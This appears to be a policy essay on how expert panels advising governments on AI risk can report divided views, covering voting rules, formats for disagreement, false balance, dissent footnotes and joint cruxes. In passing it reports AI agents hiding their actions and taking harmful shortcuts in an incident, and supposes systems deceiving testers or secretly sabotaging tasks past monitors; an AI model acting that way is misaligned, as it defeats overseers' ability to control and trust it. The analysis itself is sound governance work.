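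In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two interpretations of the incident. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel described the second interpretation as more serious but did not say how confident it was in it. The release was also more dramatic than the summary of the brief, so journalists who read only the release would have got a more alarming impression. In the release, the panel wrote that the key risk factors for loss of control had come together and that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

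Tucker and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to the first. In their view, the system did what its developers built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, they argue, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They also object to the panel's language. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but then wrote that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of their group. The critics regard agents' written reasoning as merely plausible text, which cannot reveal an intention.

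The two sides disagree about what the agents' written reasoning is evidence of, so more details of the incident would probably not settle the argument. The panel could have explained this in a paragraph, to show readers that researchers can accept the same account of the events and still draw different lessons from it.

The critics would rather avoid the question of catastrophe altogether, arguing that a company's legal liability for its conduct is already a sufficient reason to act. That argument is strong for an incident of this size but weaker for the outcomes on which experts are most divided. The panel pointed out that some losses would be too large for a single firm to cover, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing damage it could never pay for. How much governments should do beyond enforcing liability therefore depends partly on how likely such losses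 are.

The brief did not satisfy the critics' demand for openness about procedure, and in October they still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main complaints. The *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

### Voting on the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a different kind of scientific panel. Its independent experts advise the European Commission's AI Office on enforcing the law, and can alert it to general-purpose AI models that may be dangerous. The office may have to respond within weeks, so a panel that took months to agree on wording would be of little use.

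Under the European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel adopts its rules by a simple majority of its members. The secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to any the panel adopts. The rules must be public, and the panel must review them at least every two years.

They must also cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which members typically receive a draft and a deadline, and anyone who has not objected by then counts as agreeing. This saves time on routine matters, but on a disputed one it treats a member who was too busy to read the draft the same as one who was convinced by it.

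Article 8 does not require the panel's rules to cover minority opinions, though the panel is free to add such a rule. EU law does require EFSA to record them. If the panel decides by majority, a narrow vote and a unanimous one could produce the same warning about a model, and the AI Office would need the tally and the minority's reasons to tell them apart.

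## Ways to report a divided panel

An expert panel on AI that decides to publish its tally and its minority's reasons still has to choose the wording. A fictional example makes the options easier to compare. In it, a panel of 20 experts reports on the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, meaning that AI systems nobody can stop cause more than a million deaths by 2050. Eight members put the chance at 1% or less, six put it between 3% and 10%, and four put it between 20% and 50%. The other two think nobody can give a meaningful number.

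### One finding, five versions

| Form | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Agreed sentence | "Loss of control over advanced AI is a serious possibility that deserves governments' attention, although its likelihood is highly uncertain." |
| Pooled number | "The panel puts the chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe by 2050 at 10%." |
| Full spread | "Members' estimates were 0.1% (two members), 0.2%, 0.5% (three), 1% (two), 3%, 5% (three), 8%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Two members gave none." |
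| Counted positions | "Eight members put the chance at 1% or less, because they expect AI to improve gradually and people to correct failures along the way. Six put it between 3% and 10%, because they doubt that competing companies will always stop to make corrections. Four put it at 20% or more, because they expect AI systems to become able to deceive the people testing them. Two think the evidence supports no number." |
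| Conditional statements | "If today's methods of monitoring and stopping AI systems fail on systems more capable than people, members put the chance between 10% and 70%. If the methods keep working, they put it below 1%." |

A minister learns from the agreed sentence that no member insisted on dismissing the danger. But a member who puts the probability at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Ministers will notice "serious possibility" if they are already worried and "highly uncertain" if they aren't, and neither group will realise that the panel is split.

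The pooled number is the easiest to use when a minister has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. However, it is an average of 10%, which only one member gave. The panel could instead have published the median, which is 4%. The average also leaves out the two members who refused to give a number.

A pooled figure can also look more precise than it is. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, if nobody took new precautions. They warn that these averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Slightly different definitions of the levels of harm could have moved some risks across the 10% line, a caveat that headlines about the 18 risks will probably omit.

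If the report gives the full spread of estimates, the minister can see that the highest is 500 times the lowest, but not why. The member who estimated 50% may be the only one who has studied the most worrying tests, or the only one who hasn't thought carefully about the question, so the minister could be wrong to ignore the extremes, tempting as that is. Campaigners on either side can quote whichever end they like.

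Counted positions give the minister reasons that officials can check. They can still mislead, because someone has to decide where to divide the groups. On this panel, 12 of the 18 members who gave estimates put the chance at 5% or less, and 10 of the 18 put it at 3% or more. Both statements are true, but the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming. The count can also look like an election result, even though whoever appointed the panel largely determined it.

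Conditional statements show where the members disagree most. A member who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% might think that the monitoring methods have a 2% chance of failing, and that failure would lead to catastrophe a quarter of the time. A member who puts the risk at 30% might estimate a 60% chance of failure, with catastrophe following half the time. These two differ by a factor of 30 on whether the methods will fail, but only by a factor of two on what would happen next. A minister who knew this would spend research money on the methods. Readers may take the "if" as a forecast, so the panel should also print how likely its members think the condition is. Panels also have to avoid conditions that make the statement empty, such as "if people cannot control AI, they may lose control of it".

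For this panel, the counted positions and the conditional statements would probably serve a minister best together, with the individual estimates in an appendix.

### The case for plural and conditional advice

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in Nature, the science-policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that experts should resist pressure to give ministers a single "definitive" interpretation when knowledge is uncertain. He wanted their advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable interpretations even-handedly and linking each one to the assumptions, values or interests behind it.

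His main evidence was a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, so a minister who had read only one could easily have thought the question settled. But the results differed between studies by several orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

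Critics of forced consensus disagree about whether experts should quantify their uncertainty. Stirling (2019), in *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, complains that the apparently precise language of "probabilities" hides deeply intractable problems. The risk consultant Willy Aspinall, whose argument Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) summarises, also thought that forcing experts to agree can be counterproductive in complex situations, such as judging the risk of a volcanic eruption, but he wanted to quantify their uncertainty through expert elicitation. His approach seems better suited to volcanoes, where experts can test their judgement against past eruptions, than to AI catastrophes, which have no past cases. But if a panel refused to give any numbers, a minister couldn't tell a member who put the risk at 0.1% from one who put it at 50%. A panel can publish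 the numbers that members are willing to give and explain why the others declined.

An example from Stirling suggests that officials may underestimate ministers' ability to use divided advice, despite the common objection that ministers want a clear answer and will do nothing without one. In 1999, he and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked the options for genetically modified crops, and how the rankings depended on each adviser's assumptions. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. But when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of having the alternatives laid out. This is one minister's reaction, described by a researcher who worked on the study.

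There is better evidence that a split need not prevent a decision. Stirling's model was the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates, which publishes its members' disagreements. The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025) records a 5–4 vote to leave the rate unchanged, with a signed paragraph from each member. Four of the five in the majority worried that inflation would persist. The fifth, Governor Andrew Bailey, thought the risks had become more balanced but wanted to wait for more data. Readers could therefore tell that the majority was fragile and what might change it. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented the individual paragraphs as a new feature, introduced in response to Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank's work.

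The comparison with AI has limits. Rate-setters vote on an action, meet again within weeks, and soon learn from new inflation figures who was closer to the truth. An AI panel might wait decades for an answer about loss of control, and a minister who acts on the wrong view may not get another chance. But any minister facing this question has that problem, even one who has read only a sentence the whole panel agreed on.

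van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, give a political argument for showing dissent. For years, members of the Dutch parliament asked about uncertainties in climate science, and the government replied that its policies rested on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. Attacking or defending the science therefore became the most effective way to influence policy, and a dispute about values turned into one about data. If governments had argued openly about values, the researchers suggest, scientists would have had more room to disagree. This is plausible, although industries that stood to lose from climate policy would surely have attacked the science anyway.

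They also point out that the IPCC's summaries don't show where the chapters report diverging views. Moving text from the chapters to the summary would therefore be enough to achieve much of what Stirling wanted, though at the IPCC, governments would have to approve the added text.

### False balance

van der Sluijs and colleagues admit that openness about ignorance has a drawback of its own. Minority interpretations can attract so much attention that readers forget what most scientists agree on. This is the problem of false balance, in which a report presents two positions as equally supported although the evidence or the experts strongly favour one.

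One of the disputes they listed as missing from the IPCC's summaries was over the role of the sun, compared with that of people, in observed and projected climate trends. By then, the IPCC had judged it very likely that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century, so giving each side a paragraph of equal length would have badly misled a minister.

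Counting supporters only partly solves the problem. If 97% of a field holds one view and a panel of 20 has one dissenter, "19 members to one" gives roughly the right impression. But if the government has appointed five dissenters for variety, "15 to five" overstates support for their view by a factor of eight. The panel can correct for this by citing surveys of the wider field beside its own count, and by rating the evidence for each position separately from how many people hold it.

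Whether a format creates false balance also depends on the claim. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so giving several positions similar space would be fair. It would be unfair to do this for the claim that AI agents always obey the restrictions companies place on them, since the Hugging Face incident showed that they do not. A panel should therefore divide a broad topic such as loss of control into separate claims before deciding how many positions to print for each.

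In a talk reported by Curry (2011), van der Sluijs said that one way decision-makers deal with divided advice is to pick the expert who fits their agenda. Publishing how many panel members held each view, and why, does not prevent this, but it makes it easier for a parliament or a journalist to notice when, for example, a minister has chosen the view of four members out of 20.

### Dissent by governments and firms

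Some dissenters are protecting an interest. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while countries were still negotiating over the panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a way for governments to object without letting any one of them block a report. A committee of independent experts would draft an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any of these states could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 voted. The council would seek consensus on the final report and decide by a two-thirds vote if it couldn't reach one.

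Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states can attach to parts of a treaty. They accept that this differs from the IPCC's practice, but think that a panel reporting every year on a fast-changing subject cannot wait for every government to agree. The footnotes would also show who objected, which readers of an IPCC summary usually cannot see. However, 27 governments acting together could rewrite a finding against the wishes of the experts who drafted it, and the experts would have no right to a footnote of their own. The experts would agree on the whole report by consensus, following a norm of including all credible positions, so a member with an unusual view would depend on colleagues to consider it credible.

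Adding a footnote takes a government almost no effort, so a government with a large AI industry could object to every inconvenient paragraph. The panel could discourage this by requiring governments to give evidence against a specific passage, as EFSA requires of its dissenting members. It could also print governments' footnotes separately from experts' disagreements, so that readers don't mistake diplomatic positions for scientific ones.

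The Oxford proposal is stricter for companies. An advisory council of AI firms could add a footnote only if its members approved it unanimously, and the same rule would apply to a similar council for civil society. This would prevent a single company from using the report to defend its product. But companies could still agree on footnotes that serve their shared interests, such as avoiding expensive tests. The rule would also stop a lone firm from adding a footnote to warn governments about something its competitors preferred not to discuss.

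When AI companies report on their own products, the greater worry is that they will leave out dissent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for companies' published reports on new models, starting with tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. One of its 28 criteria covers disagreement. At a minimum, the company must state whether there was any notable uncertainty or disagreement about how to interpret the results, and say so explicitly if there was none. For full credit, it must also summarise the disagreement and explain how it dealt with it.

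The standard includes sample text about an invented company. Three of the eight core members of its safety team disagree with a "Medium Risk" rating, each for a different reason:

- One finds some qualitative observations from a study with human volunteers more worrying than its numerical results, and wants a higher rating as a precaution.
- Another doubts that the simulated attacks were good enough to predict what well-funded attackers could do, and wants four to six more weeks of them.
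- The third thinks the company has underestimated how much users will improve the model after its release.

Three outside experts then review the dispute and support the rating by two to one, but consider the minority's concerns technically sound. The company's leaders keep the rating, strengthen monitoring and schedule an earlier re-evaluation. They also share both positions with the British and American government institutes that test AI. The example is useful because the dissent changes what the company does even though the dissenters lose. It would be even more useful if one dissenter had thought the rating too high, since companies also need to know how to report that kind of dissent.

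McCaslin and colleagues argue against relying on a firm's word, citing tobacco companies, Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. They acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to check compliance with some of their criteria. The required statement that nobody disagreed may still have some effect, because executives who signed it falsely would be in trouble if an employee later published emails showing the disagreement.

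Employees and panel members may also suffer for dissenting. In 2003, Stirling served on a British government review of the science of genetically modified crops, which reported uncertainties and divergent views openly. He writes that the minutes formally documented covert attempts to damage his career, the only such case he knew of on a British science advisory committee. Some members of an AI panel might therefore prefer a count without names, like the one in the STREAM example. Anonymity also reduces the influence of status and the pressure to conform, which is one reason Delphi studies such as the one by Saeri and colleagues use it.

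Readers need to know about a dissenter's interests, however, which is why Dang wants minority reports to be signed. As a compromise, a panel could describe each group without naming its members, for example, "three of these eight members have worked for AI companies". On a panel of 20, though, colleagues and journalists will often guess the names. Members who work for governments or AI companies probably need more protection than professors with permanent posts, and they would be the first to withhold their views if every dissenter had to sign.

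### Writing the cruxes together

When each side writes its own position, it tends to answer the weakest version of the other's. Opponents can instead write a joint statement of what they disagree about and what would change their minds. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes a related research method, adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests.

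A panel could begin by sorting its disagreements into the types of premise that Koçak and colleagues used to sort arguments about AI: definitions, facts, causes and values. It should settle the definitions first. For each remaining disagreement about facts or causes, the opponents look for a yes-or-no question that events or tests will answer within a few years. Each then writes down how likely they think a "yes" is, and what they would estimate the main risk to be after each answer.

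Suppose two members of the fictional panel choose this question: by the end of 2028, will independent testers find that monitoring catches at least 95% of cases in which a leading AI system secretly sabotages a task? They might answer as follows.

| | Member at 30% | Member at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 80% |
| Estimate of catastrophe after a yes | 14% | 0.2% |
| Estimate of catastrophe after a no | 34% | 1.7% |

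The panel can check that each member's answers are consistent, because

current estimate = chance of yes × estimate after yes + chance of no × estimate after no.

For the worried member, this is 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 34% = 30%. The gap between the two members is now 29.5 percentage points. A yes result would cut it to 13.8, and a no result would widen it to 32.3. Both members expect the gap to shrink on average, because each expects a result that would move the other. A minister who reads the table knows which test to pay for and how to interpret the result.

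The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data from the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, includes conditional forecasts of this kind. A question scores zero if its answer would not change someone's estimate, so a member cannot appear open-minded by naming an irrelevant observation. The collaboration changed few minds, and Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, treats it as a case study of the method's limits. A panel should therefore ask for cruxes to inform its readers, without relying on them to bring its members to agreement.

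The STREAM standard applies a similar idea to companies. A report must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and gets full credit only if it also says whether the company registered these conditions in advance. In the sample text, the company tells the two government institutes before testing that it will raise the risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that testers get past the model's safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. Without such a commitment, a company could decide after a bad result that the test was unimportant.

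Two groups with opposite views on AI have tried writing together. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that predicts gradual effects like those of electricity or the internet. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides identify a disagreement much like the condition in the fictional panel's report. The *AI 2027* side expects control methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, unless researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The other side thinks these methods will help manage AI even without a full solution to alignment.

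The *Normal Technology* side also said that it would consider its framework to have failed if AI systems that match top humans at virtually everything came into use within a decade, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI systems began to improve themselves repeatedly. But some members of the two groups had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They said they were still working on measures that would show which future was approaching.

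The essay also shows that opponents can make the same mistake. Both sides expected AI to still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, and that forecast has already proved wrong. Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence than agreement among allies, but less so here because both groups had read the same research and tested the same AI systems.

A panel should not expect its members to agree on a position between their views. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between two views of AI. One view implies preparing for a sudden break and the other for gradual change, and a minister who planned for the average might be ready for neither.

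### What a divided panel can agree on

Members who disagree about a probability can still agree on an action if it is worth taking even at the lowest estimate. Suppose a measure costs *C*, and would prevent a fraction *r* of catastrophes that would each do damage *L*. Counting only those benefits, it is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe without it is greater than

*C* / (*r* × *L*).

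If a catastrophe would do 20 trillion euros of damage, a system of audits and incident reports that costs 1 billion and prevents a tenth of catastrophes is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.05%. All 18 members of the fictional panel who gave estimates put it higher than that, so they can agree on the system without settling their other disagreements. A long halt in AI development that costs 2 trillion and prevents 80% of catastrophes is worthwhile only above 12.5%. On these figures, four members would support the halt and 14 would not. Better wording cannot resolve that disagreement, so the minister has to decide whose estimate to trust.

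A panel whose mandate rules out recommendations could instead publish the level of risk above which each measure is worth its cost. For example, it could report that a measure is worth its cost to anyone who puts the risk above 0.05%. Members who disagree about the risk could still check this statement, but they would have to agree on the measure's costs and effects, and on how to value a million lives.

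The two groups in the Asterisk essay reached a similar agreement, sometimes for different reasons. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government, and neither wants current AI systems to have autonomous control over nuclear weapons or data centres. Both also think governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly, although one side expects practical bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth in abilities. Such agreement is most likely on measures that are cheap, easy to reverse, or also useful against ordinary harms. But a government may adopt the agreed measures and think it has done enough, when the worried side considers them only a start. A report should therefore state which members think the agreed measures are sufficient.

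Panel members can often agree on what to monitor more easily than on what to do. They only have to accept that an observation would be informative, and members who expect opposite results both have a reason to want it. On loss of control, for example, they could agree to track how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves and how often the systems' mistakes get past human reviewers. They would have to agree in advance on how to measure these things and who gets access to the companies' data, or they will end up arguing about the measurements instead.

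A panel can also agree on what it cannot rule out. Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that it is better for governments to think about extreme scenarios in advance, even when nobody knows how likely they are, than to be surprised by them. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" would be as vague on its own here as it was in the IPCC's 2021 summary, so the fictional panel could instead write, "No member who gave an estimate put the chance below 1 in 1,000, and the two who gave none would not rule it out." A minister could compare that figure with the risks that governments already accept from dams or nuclear power stations. The members who estimated 0.1% and 50% could both sign the sentence without misstating their views.
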